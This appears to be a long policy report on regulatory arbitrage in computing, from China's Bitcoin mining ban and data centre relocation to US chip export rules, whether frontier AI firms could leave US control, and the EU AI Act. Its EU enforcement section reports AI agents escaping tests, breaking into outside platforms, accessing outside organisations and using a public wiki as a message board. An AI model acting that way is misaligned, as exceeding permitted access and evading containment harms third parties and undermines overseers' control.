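*New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021) reports that China's share of Bitcoin mining had been falling for well over a year before the ban. The share was 44 per cent in May, according to *The Great Mining Migration* (DSHR's Blog, 2021), 34.3 per cent in June, and zero in July and August. In September it was back at 22.3 per cent, behind only the United States at 27.7 per cent, according to *China may have massive underground bitcoin mining operations despite ban last year* (South China Morning Post).

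The world total recovered almost as fast as it fell. It reached a low of 57 exahashes per second (EH/s), or 57 billion billion guesses per second, on 27 June. By 21 December it had returned to 194 EH/s, close to its level before the ban, and in February 2022 it reached a record 248 EH/s, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022).

Part of the reason is how Bitcoin pays miners. *The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans* (2024) explains that the total reward doesn't depend on how much mining takes place. If half the machines stop, each of the others earns about twice as much. China's ban would therefore have given miners elsewhere a reason to expand even if no Chinese machines had been moved abroad.

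Many mining machines crossed the border from China into Kazakhstan. *The Geopolitics behind the Cryptocurrency Mining in Kazakhstan* (2023) describes trucks full of them arriving, and local mining companies getting many calls from owners looking for somewhere to plug them in.

### How much really moved

China's apparent return to Bitcoin mining in September probably did not involve miners moving back. CoinDesk's *China Can't Seem to Stop Bitcoin Mining* (2022) argues that many never left, and that they hid their locations only while the crackdown looked serious.

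The Cambridge figures support this. They imply that the world total rose by 16 EH/s, from about 121 in August to 137 in September. But China's reported computing power rose by 30.5 EH/s in the same month, so the rest of the world's must have fallen by 14.5. Miners abroad had no obvious reason to switch off that many machines while the industry was recovering. More likely, those machines had been in China all along and had connected through foreign addresses. In August, Ireland and Germany together appeared to have 9 per cent of the world's mining, although the Cambridge researchers knew of almost none in either country.

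Electricity use is harder to disguise. George and colleagues compared China's four main mining provinces with its other provinces, and five American mining states with the other states, before and after China's mining ban. Monthly consumption fell by 1,692 gigawatt-hours in each Chinese mining province and rose by 419 in each American mining state. In total, monthly consumption fell by 6,768 gigawatt-hours in China and rose by 2,095 in the United States, so leakage was 31 per cent. For electricity from fossil fuels it was 37 per cent, partly because old American coal plants ran for longer.

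These estimates can be consistent with the full recovery of Bitcoin's computing power, because leakage should include only the growth abroad that the ban caused. Miners outside China were already expanding, newer machines make more guesses with the same electricity, and some of the recovery happened secretly in China.

Even so, the true leakage was probably above a third, because the calculation covers only China and the United States. George and colleagues found little change in other mining countries as a group, but Kazakhstan's share more than doubled between April and August. The group average could hide that rise because Russia and Iran later lost computing power.

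After China banned Bitcoin mining, its exports of mining equipment to the main mining countries rose by 30 per cent compared with exports of similar electronics, according to customs records, and most of the increase went to the United States. The Chinese government could have made this shift harder by restricting exports, since a single Beijing company, Bitmain, had made about 70 per cent of the world's Bitcoin mining machines in 2018. It let companies go on exporting the machines even though it had banned their use at home.

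### How other governments responded

Kazakhstan's government soon regretted the boom. By November 2021 the country was short of electricity, and officials estimated that illegal mining farms might be using twice as much power as the registered ones (Fortune, 2021). President Tokayev complained that the country saw practically no financial return. The government raised taxes on miners and began closing unregistered farms. After power cuts and a week-long internet shutdown, Kazakhstan's Bitcoin-mining capacity fell from 27.3 EH/s in October to 24.8 EH/s in January.

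Some American states courted Bitcoin miners, while another country that received them tightened its rules within months. The difference probably had more to do with spare electricity than with attitudes to regulation. Georgia, Texas and Kentucky had more than half of American mining at the end of 2021, and the Cambridge researchers list favourable state laws among the possible reasons, along with cheap electricity and available sites.

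China's 2021 ban on Bitcoin mining has weakened over time. Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025) put the country's share of global hashrate at 14.1 per cent in late 2025, or about 145 EH/s. That hashrate is twice China's level in May 2021, although machines have become more efficient and the two estimates come from different sources. Blockhead's *China Reclaims Position as Major Bitcoin Mining Hub Despite 2021 Ban* (2025) summarises a Reuters report that miners were using cheap power and surplus data centre space in provinces such as Xinjiang. Even a government with unusual control over its companies and power grid could not keep small, scattered sites closed.

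### Singapore and Johor

Singapore has little land and generates most of its electricity from imported gas. The government stopped approving new data centres in 2019, when Singapore was already one of Asia's largest markets for them. It ended the pause in January 2022 but kept rationing capacity. In 2023 it selected four projects with a total of about 80 megawatts, and in 2024 it promised at least 300 megawatts more over the following years.

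Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait from Singapore, has cheaper land and power and can serve Singapore's customers with almost no delay. Its data centre capacity was about 10 megawatts in 2021, and by 2024 a few hundred megawatts were running. The market researcher DC Byte's 2024 count of more than 1.3 gigawatts, often quoted as evidence of how much capacity Singapore pushed out, includes sites under construction or only planned. By late 2025 Johor had approved around 50 projects, of which fewer than 20 were operating.

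Even Johor's operating capacity isn't all leakage from Singapore. Johor still had very little two years into the pause, although a data centre takes about that long to build. Most of the growth came after 2022, when demand for AI was rising everywhere. Some of the customers were Chinese companies renting chips they could not buy at home. Singapore, which had about 1.4 gigawatts in 2024 after decades of building, could hardly have found room for all of Johor's projects under any policy. The restriction probably sent some data centres to Johor and made the state better known to developers, but nobody seems to have measured its effect separately from those of price and demand.

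Johor then ran into some of Singapore's problems. In 2024 a new state committee turned down almost 30 per cent of applications, mainly to protect water and power supplies. In 2025 Malaysia introduced an electricity tariff that raised data centres' bills, and Johor stopped approving the types of data centre that use the most water. Like Kazakhstan, Johor became stricter after the industry moved in and the problems became visible.

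The state is still open to data centres, though. Lee (2026) reports in *CSPs expand Malaysia AI server hubs as Southeast Asia grows* that Microsoft and Google are leading the next expansion of AI capacity in Malaysia, and that its pace will depend on whether sites of several hundred megawatts can get land and power.

### Local opposition in the United States

Americans increasingly object to data centres near their homes. *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer*, published in September 2026 by AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Arab Gulf states, cites a Gallup poll in which 70 per cent opposed building AI data centres in their area. In another poll, opposition rose from 49 to 61 per cent in four months. Majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents were opposed.

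These views had legal consequences on 3 November 2026, when voters in ten states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centre construction, according to CNBC's count in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). Opponents of data centres talked about electricity bills, water and air pollution.

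It is too early to know what effect those votes will have, but there are figures for earlier disputes. Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition to data centres, found that such opposition blocked $18 billion of projects and delayed another $46 billion between May 2024 and March 2025. The climate news site Heatmap counted at least 25 projects that developers cancelled in 2025 after local opposition, about four times as many as in 2024. The projects cancelled in 2025 would have used at least 4.7 gigawatts of power in total.

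Cancelling a project does not necessarily reduce total capacity, because developers often look at several sites before they build and can try the next county if they lose a vote. In Tucson, Arizona, the city council voted unanimously in August 2025 not to annex the site of a large data centre called Project Blue, which would have used the city's water. The developer kept the site, which was outside the city limits, and switched to a design cooled mainly by air. The city's refusal left the project outside its jurisdiction but still reduced the amount of water it would use.

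Besides local opposition, data centres face limits on the grid. AGSI cites an International Energy Agency estimate that these limits could delay around 20 per cent of planned projects. American utilities imported 71 per cent of their large power transformers in 2023, and new White House restrictions on foreign grid equipment may worsen the transformer shortage. A project can wait years for a connection even in a town that wants it, and if its owner then builds in another country, local opposition is not the main reason.

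### American companies in the Gulf and Malaysia

AGSI reports that these constraints are leading Silicon Valley to explore sites abroad, and that Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates hope to host some of them. The best-known project is in Abu Dhabi, where OpenAI and its partners announced a 1-gigawatt data centre in May 2025, with the first 200 megawatts planned for 2026. It is part of a campus that could eventually reach 5 gigawatts. Later that year, Elon Musk's xAI announced a 500-megawatt data centre in Saudi Arabia with the state-backed company Humain.

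OpenAI has signed a multi-year agreement with the Australian company Firmus for dedicated capacity at two sites in Malaysia, according to *OpenAI taps Firmus for Malaysia data center capacity* (Wang, 2026). Amazon and Microsoft already run cloud services from data centres they opened there in 2024 and 2025.

Most of the large figures here are for planned capacity, and the plans in the United States are much larger. According to AGSI, OpenAI alone has announced two chip deals, with Nvidia and Broadcom, for at least 10 gigawatts each. The first 200 megawatts due in Abu Dhabi are about 1 per cent of that total.

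The Abu Dhabi and Saudi agreements came before most of the cancellations and the ballot measures, which also counts against a simple account in which American voters drove the industry overseas. The Gulf states offered money, energy and fast permission, and their governments wanted their own AI services. Amazon's and Microsoft's Malaysian data centres serve customers in Asia, who would want capacity nearby even if every American town welcomed data centres. American restrictions could still affect where companies build next, particularly if votes like those of November 2026 spread to the states with the most available power.

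### Why AI training is harder to move

A Bitcoin mining machine works independently of other machines. It needs power, simple cooling and a modest internet connection, and its owner can switch it off for an hour when electricity is expensive. Many miners keep their machines in shipping containers, partly because they expect trouble with regulators.

Chips that train a frontier model have to exchange results constantly, so developers put thousands of them close together and connect them with very fast links. A large cluster also needs liquid cooling, a power contract for hundreds of megawatts and engineers who can fix faults before they interrupt training. George and colleagues conclude that AI data centres are less mobile than Bitcoin mining farms in the short term, but more mobile than traditional heavy industry.

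A slow move is expensive because the hardware has a limited useful life. If mining machines and AI chips are both useful for five years, a miner who needs three months to move loses 5 per cent of that life, while an AI developer whose chips sit idle for two years loses 40 per cent. The developer would do better to finish the new site before shipping the chips, but it would then have to obey the old jurisdiction's rules for those two years.

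The experience of mining companies since then shows that the power connection is the hardest part of a data centre to replace. *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026) describes money moving out of Bitcoin mining and into AI. Several American miners have leased their sites to AI companies, which want the power connections and have no use for the mining machines.

AI computing can nevertheless shift in three ways that don't require anyone to move a working cluster:

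- **New construction.** If a developer doubles its capacity every year, three-quarters of what it will run in two years doesn't exist yet. It can put the new part abroad and leave the old part where it is.
- **Rerouting.** A developer can answer users' requests from whichever data centre has room. George and colleagues point out that cloud companies can already reallocate AI work among sites around the world. This is easier for running a finished model than for training a new one.
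- **Changing the use.** Bitcoin machines can do only one kind of calculation, but AI chips are flexible. When the cryptocurrency Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022, its miners had general-purpose graphics chips left over. George and colleagues estimate that miners switched about 30 per cent of Ethereum's computing power to other currencies almost at once, although they call the figure rough.

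Flexible chips also helped Ethereum in China. *Explaining Sustained Blockchain Decentralization with Quasi-Experiments* (2025) compared how widely mining was spread among participants and found that the ban made Bitcoin mining more concentrated for at least six months but had little effect on Ethereum mining. For AI, this means a government can't judge its control over training only by counting the data centres developers built for that purpose, because a large cluster that serves customers today could train a model next month.

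The restrictions in China, Singapore, Malaysia and American towns concerned finance, land, water and power. They show that computing can move, but not that AI safety rules make it move. A company that loses its electricity or building permit can't continue at that site, but one that has to test its models can stay and run the tests, which may well take less money and time than building elsewhere.

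Moving chips abroad may not exempt a developer from a safety rule. If American law required tests of every model that an American company trains, OpenAI would have to test a model it trained in Malaysia. If the law covered only models trained in the United States, OpenAI might only need to rent data centre capacity in Malaysia to avoid it, provided the sites had enough linked chips to train the model.

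## Frontier AI computing and whether it can escape national control

A developer can train a frontier model abroad only if it can find enough advanced chips there and keep using them. That depends on where the chips are, who owns them, and which governments can cut off the supply.

### Where the compute is

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, uses customs records and domestic production data to estimate where AI chips end up. Its *Geopolitics of AI* reports that the United States has received 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 and China about 10 per cent, including the chips China makes itself. The American share is growing, and was 78 per cent of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on Epoch AI's data. China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips by number, so its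 average chip has roughly half the computing power of the average chip elsewhere.

Stanford HAI's AI Index counts more than 5,400 data centres in the United States, over ten times as many as in any other country. But that figure includes data centres of every size and purpose, most of which would be useless for training a frontier model.

Ownership is concentrated too, with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle holding an estimated 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. But Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* points out that most frontier developers don't own the chips they train on. OpenAI's planned capacity in Malaysia, for instance, will be supplied by an Australian company. Malaysia could inspect the site or cut its power, Australia could regulate the supplier, and the United States could regulate OpenAI and, through export law, the chips.

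All these figures are estimates, and some cover only part of the world. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* describes a database, built from satellite images and permits, that covered about 44 per cent of global AI compute across 86 sites in September 2026. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes an earlier dataset that covered only 10 to 20 per cent. It gave the United States about 75 per cent of the total and China 15 per cent. Because the two datasets used different methods, China's share may have fallen less than the drop from 15 to 10 per cent suggests. The American share is about three-quarters by either method.

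### Why leaving the United States would be hard

*Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, by the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, argues that the companies using this compute are stuck in the United States. It considers a company that wants to escape the American government's reach, perhaps because of a restrictive federal law. The company would have to move its chips, money, staff and model weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model. If it kept renting from American cloud providers, the government could still enforce restrictions through them.

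The chips are the largest obstacle. Under American law, shipping controlled chips out of the country is an export even if the owner stays the same, and the president can change the list of controlled items without asking Congress. The company could try to buy new chips abroad instead, but chip manufacturers depend on American equipment and software, so the government could press them to refuse. It would have to press only a few manufacturers, since almost all advanced AI chips pass through packaging plants in Taiwan.

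Redwood Research also thinks the company couldn't move its chips in secret, because smugglers typically move a few thousand at a time and a frontier developer would need millions. Epoch AI's estimates make this a little less certain, because small shipments can evidently add up. It estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s, a standard Nvidia AI chip, into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total compute. But the smuggling took several years and many buyers, and officials would find it much easier to watch one famous company with a few very large sites.

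Money would be nearly as hard to move. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president freeze assets and block transactions in which a foreigner has an interest, after declaring an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. If the president used these powers against the company, any bank that wants to do business in the United States would have to turn it away, and it would lose its American investors. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the act does not authorise tariffs. Redwood Research replies that tariffs are taxes, whereas stopping a company from leaving would be a direct restriction.

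Model weights are the easiest part to move. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Redwood Research says that taking the weights abroad would be illegal, but this is the weakest step in its argument. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, added a control on the weights of certain advanced models in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The government never enforced that framework, and in November 2026 it deleted the export classification for weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

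The emergency powers may not fill that gap, because the act exempts "informational materials". Federal judges relied partly on that exemption in 2020 when they blocked the first Trump administration's orders against TikTok, and a developer could argue that weights qualify too. The government could write a new control, but a determined employee could copy the weights first. The need for chips protects the government, because the weights are worth much less without them. A company needs large amounts of compute to serve its customers, and more to train the next model.

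Staff can leave an AI company and found a new developer, but it would start some way behind. Former researchers from Meta and Google DeepMind founded Mistral in Paris, and the American government did not try to stop them. Redwood Research accepts that people could leave with their own money, but doubts they would remember enough to compete with companies that kept their code and weights.

The remaining premise is that the government would want to use these powers. Redwood Research compares a frontier company's departure to Lockheed Martin announcing a move to Canada, and quotes a 2025 White House plan that calls AI dominance a "national security imperative". Stronger evidence came in June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which shows that it is willing to use such controls against an American frontier developer.

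### What the argument leaves open

A company could leave a country gradually by building its new data centres abroad. Epoch AI finds that the largest data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years, and that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months. If that continues, the largest site in two years will have about eleven times the capacity of today's largest. The chips a company left behind would then be a small part of its total.

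Redwood Research expects a backlash against even a gradual move, and notes that the Biden administration wrote a rule requiring companies to keep at least half their compute in the United States. That rule was part of the framework that the government never enforced and has rescinded. Current policy leaves American companies fairly free to build abroad. The government could still cut off their chips later, but might not object until much of the capacity was already abroad.

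Another objection is that the US government has loosened controls on chip exports to China, its main rival. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed the policy on some of these exports from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. A government that is willing to allow chip sales to China might seem unlikely to stop an American company from moving to Canada.

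Redwood Research gives three reasons to expect otherwise. Chip sales earn money for American companies, and they can make other countries dependent on American technology. The government can also end the sales later, whereas it can't easily force a company that has left to come back. The last reason is the most convincing, because it holds even if an administration cares little about export controls.

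The argument is even less reassuring because the American government may want lax rules itself. Redwood Research shows that a company probably couldn't escape a strict federal rule if the president wanted to enforce it, but it doesn't show that such a rule will exist. If Washington prefers light regulation, American developers will have no strict federal rule to escape. The president can also choose whether to use these powers, so one who disliked a safety law that Congress had passed could let a company escape it.

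The argument also applies only to the United States. Britain or Canada could not stop a developer from leaving by cutting off its American chips, so either could lose one, or fail to attract one, as the arbitrage argument predicts. Export controls also do not stop a company from moving from California to Texas. A strict American rule could still shift AI development to Chinese developers.

### When AI companies have threatened to leave

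AI companies' actual threats to leave have mostly concerned a market or a state. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in London that the company would try to comply with the EU's planned AI Act but would stop operating there if it couldn't. Two days later he said OpenAI had no plans to leave, and that September the company announced an office in Dublin. The final Act still contained duties for developers of general-purpose models. Leaving would have meant giving up European customers, which would have cost much more than moving an office.

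In August 2024 OpenAI warned that SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest models, could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. The bill's author replied that the bill would apply to any developer doing business in California, wherever its headquarters were. The governor vetoed the bill the next month. He objected mainly to its focus on the largest models, so it is hard to know whether OpenAI's warning influenced him.

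The following year, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California if its attorney general blocked the company's plan to restructure. OpenAI denied that it planned to leave. In October 2025 the attorney general let the restructuring proceed and listed OpenAI's promise to stay in California among the concessions he had won. That suggests the possibility of a move had some value in the negotiations.

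Manus, a company that makes an AI agent, moved from China to Singapore in 2025. Meta agreed to buy it that December. China's Commerce Ministry began a review in January 2026, and in April Beijing ordered the companies to undo the deal. Manus ran other companies' models and had no large clusters, so it could move far more easily than a frontier developer. But China still claimed power over it after it left, and Redwood Research expects Washington to behave the same way.

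### How Chinese companies rented American chips

In the clearest case of regulatory arbitrage in AI computing, Chinese developers used data centres in Southeast Asia to avoid American export controls. The same method would work for avoiding a safety rule.

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In November 2023 it closed an obvious loophole by requiring a licence to export these chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the company itself is elsewhere. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restates this rule. An exporter therefore needs a licence to sell the chips to a Malaysian subsidiary of ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok.

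But it could rent them from a non-Chinese company that had bought them legally. BIS had concluded in January 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network is not an export, and repeated this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Export law applies to goods, software and technology that cross a border or change hands. In a rental, the chips stay where they are and keep the same owner, while the customer sends data and receives results.

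In June 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia with 60 hard drives full of training data in their luggage. They used about 300 rented Nvidia servers to build a model and planned to take the results home. By that November, according to the *Financial Times*, Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest models in Southeast Asian data centres. In March 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that ByteDance planned to use about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Malaysia through a local cloud company. Those chips have about as much computing power as 80,000 H100s. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls remote access "a path of least resistance" for companies that can't import the chips.

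The total compute that Chinese companies rent abroad is hard to establish, because customs records list a rented chip as an import of the country where it sits. Epoch AI's estimate that China has about 10 per cent of the world's compute therefore leaves out this rented compute. Smuggling is a separate route, although it can run through the same countries. Juniewicz compares Chinese and Malaysian trade records for 2024 and 2025 in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

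Renting suited almost everyone directly involved. Chinese developers got better chips than they could buy at home, data centre owners got customers, and Nvidia sold more chips. Johor's rapid growth came partly from this demand. None of them had much reason to ask for a stricter rule, and the host governments would have lost investment by imposing one.

### The American rules of November 2026

Members of Congress tried to close the gap by redefining what BIS can control. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate foreigners' use of controlled chips over the internet, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. The administration then used BIS's existing powers to issue a new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took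 effect on 19 November.

The rule leaves much of the old position on cloud computing in place and regulates the delivery of the chips instead. Its main requirements are:

- **Data centres with Chinese customers.** A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide a significant amount of compute to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. A centre that takes on such customers later needs a licence too.
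- **Five countries.** Advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil need a licence whoever the customer is, because BIS considers the risk of diversion high. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the supplier reports the shipments.
- **Existing contracts.** Data centres that already provide this much compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions".

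A significant amount means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. The servers the four engineers used in Malaysia would probably total about three times the threshold, and ByteDance's 36,000 B200s would total more than a hundred times the threshold.

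A company could still train a useful model below the threshold. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, in about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same processing score as the H100. With 750 such chips, the same training would take about five months. A frontier model of 2026 needs much more computation, so training it on that many chips would take far too long. Spreading the training run over several sites wouldn't avoid the limit, because the rule adds together data centres that share their work through a network.

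A gap that may matter more is the rule's exemption for commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what people see. ByteDance runs one of the largest in the world. AI chips can switch between uses, so a data centre owner would have to know what its customer is computing to tell whether the exemption applies, and cloud companies normally try not to look at that.

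Lawyers at Morrison Foerster note that the rule also makes "contestable" assertions about whether earlier rental arrangements were legal. If BIS acts on them, data centre owners could face penalties for business they thought was permitted. Some may therefore turn away Chinese customers without waiting to see whether a licence is available.

The rule also puts pressure on other governments. BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and may respond with import restrictions or new licence requirements on chips. A government that ignored evasion to attract data centres could therefore lose access to the chips they need. This resembles the American and British tactic of 1987, when the two countries made access to New York and London conditional on joining common bank rules.

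It is too early to measure the effect on where Chinese companies train their models, and most of the evidence so far consists of reactions:

- China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).
- Singapore's government said it was reviewing the rule, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026).
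- In Malaysia, The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026) reported that projects dependent on Chinese demand could be in trouble, in an industry already facing questions about financing and returns.

The effect will only become clear after the February deadline. BIS will review applications for data centres with Chinese customers case by case, so it could refuse nearly all of them or approve enough to leave the rental business largely as it was.

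### What a chokepoint can and can't do

Chips are a chokepoint because few companies can make them and all of them need American technology. For now, Chinese developers have no good substitute. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory chips, that figure could fall to about 1 per cent by 2028. Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

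This gives the American government a power that no bank regulator had. British regulators could raise capital requirements, but they couldn't stop a foreign lender from obtaining money. The United States can restrict who uses a chip even when it sits in a Malaysian-owned data centre in Malaysia. Even so, Chinese companies rented chips abroad for years before the United States restricted the practice. It had the technical ability to close the gap all along, but the political decision to do so took time.

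The same government also loosened and tightened its chip policy within a year. In January 2026 it eased sales of some advanced chips to China, and in November it made it harder to rent them to Chinese companies in Malaysia. BIS (2026) announced that the November rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS hadn't written. Because the control depends so heavily on the White House, it can change whenever the White House changes its mind.

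The November rule also does not directly address safety. A customer's access to the chips depends on where it has its headquarters, not on whether it tests its models or secures their weights. A reckless American developer can therefore expand in Malaysia if its supplier files the right reports, even though a careful Chinese developer would need a licence. In the race models, slowing one group of developers can reduce the danger, but it can also make a rival more willing to take risks to catch up.

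Washington could attach safety conditions to the same licences. It already requires suppliers to find out who will use the chips and how much compute they will get, so it could require any developer whose compute exceeds a much higher threshold to pass specified tests before receiving more. This would cover developers in Malaysia, Britain or the Gulf without a treaty, and moving abroad wouldn't help them avoid it. It would not bind Chinese developers that used only Chinese chips.

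Other governments have less choice. Taiwan has the main factories for the most advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print them, so either government could in theory impose its own conditions. But both depend on the United States for security, and ASML's machines contain American parts. The United States could probably extend strict rules to most frontier AI development. If it chose lax rules, its allies could still keep a dangerous model out of their markets, but they would struggle to stop anyone from training it.

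## The European Union's AI Act

The European Union has few of the world's AI chips, but it can set conditions for selling AI to its 450 million people. Its AI Act sets such conditions for frontier models, wherever developers train them. Whether these conditions also improve safety outside Europe depends largely on how easily a developer can limit its compliance to European customers.

### Duties for the most capable models

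The Act regulates AI systems, such as a tool for sorting job applications, and the general-purpose models they are built on. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* gives the Commission's test for a general-purpose model: it can generate language, and its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations. Above 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk", meaning it could do large-scale harm across the EU. A developer can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate a smaller model as posing a systemic risk. DeepSeek's V3, one of the best open models of its day, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the presumption would not have covered it.

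Developers of general-purpose models must document them, summarise their training data and have a policy on copyright. If a model poses a systemic risk, its developer must also:

- test it, including with deliberate attempts to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce the systemic risks
- report serious incidents "without undue delay"
- protect the model and the computers that hold it against theft and tampering

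The Act leaves the details to a voluntary code, which independent experts wrote and the Commission endorsed. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that companies can follow the code to show they comply with the Act. Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties but must prove their compliance another way.

The Code's safety chapter requires every signatory to assess four risks: loss of human control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The developer decides in advance how much risk is acceptable, tests the model against that level and sends the results to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The developer must also report an incident within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm.

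Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A developer with a turnover of €50 billion could therefore be fined up to €1.5 billion. In the earlier example of a race for a $100 billion prize, a six-month delay cost a lab about $9 billion in expected winnings, so a lab in that position might prefer to risk the fine. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale in Europe, or withdraw or recall the model, which would probably worry a large developer more than a fine.

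The Act binds foreign developers because it regulates access to the EU market. Article 2, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on that market, whether their company is in the Union or "in a third country".

### Enforcement by the end of 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine developers until a year later, as Soares (2026) explains in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. More than 30 companies received them, Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. Developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about their safety duties, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways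 for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

Several models had meanwhile escaped from tests. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. In November the Commission asked for more information, including the number of incidents and how the companies had changed their safety practices, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

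*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in early December the Commission was preparing to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly that month or in January. Officially, the Commission was still assessing their replies. It had not yet fined a frontier developer or ordered one to withdraw a model.

The duty to report incidents has had mixed results. OpenAI filed a report after its agents used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. But according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), it did not report an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a library of software packages. Outside researchers made that attack public in September. The EU is supposed to be an independent check on American developers, but in this case it depended on a developer to report its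 own failure.

### The California effect and the Brussels effect

The idea that strict rules can spread from one market to others comes from car emission standards. American law let California set stricter standards than the rest of the country, and carmakers complied because they did not want to lose Californian buyers. Other states adopted the same standards, and in 1990 Congress tightened the national ones to match. In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect. Part of the effect is political, because a company that already meets a strict standard gains if its competitors have to meet it too. German carmakers, who already built cleaner cars for American buyers, supported stricter standards in Europe.

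The law professor Anu Bradford described a European version in a 2012 article and a 2020 book, both called *The Brussels Effect*. In the *de facto* effect, companies follow EU rules worldwide because that is easier than making two products. In the *de jure* effect, other governments copy the rules. Bradford lists five conditions for the first:

1. The market is large enough that companies won't give it up.
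2. The regulator has the expertise and powers to enforce its rules.
3. It chooses stricter rules than other governments do.
4. The rules apply to something that can't easily move away, such as consumers.
5. Companies can't cheaply make a separate product for that market.

Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) applied this theory to the draft AI Act in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*. They concluded that both effects were likely for parts of the EU's AI rules, and that the EU would probably have more influence than the US or China. They thought the *de facto* effect was particularly likely for large American companies selling high-risk systems. But they wrote before ChatGPT came out, and the Commission's original draft had no duties for general-purpose models. Their conclusion may therefore be wrong for frontier models, even if it holds for hiring software.

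### Whether frontier models meet the conditions

Europe's market is probably large enough that AI developers would rather comply with the Act than leave. OpenAI threatened to leave in 2023 but withdrew the threat two days later, and it later signed the Code. Chinese developers have less reason to comply because they have a large protected market at home.

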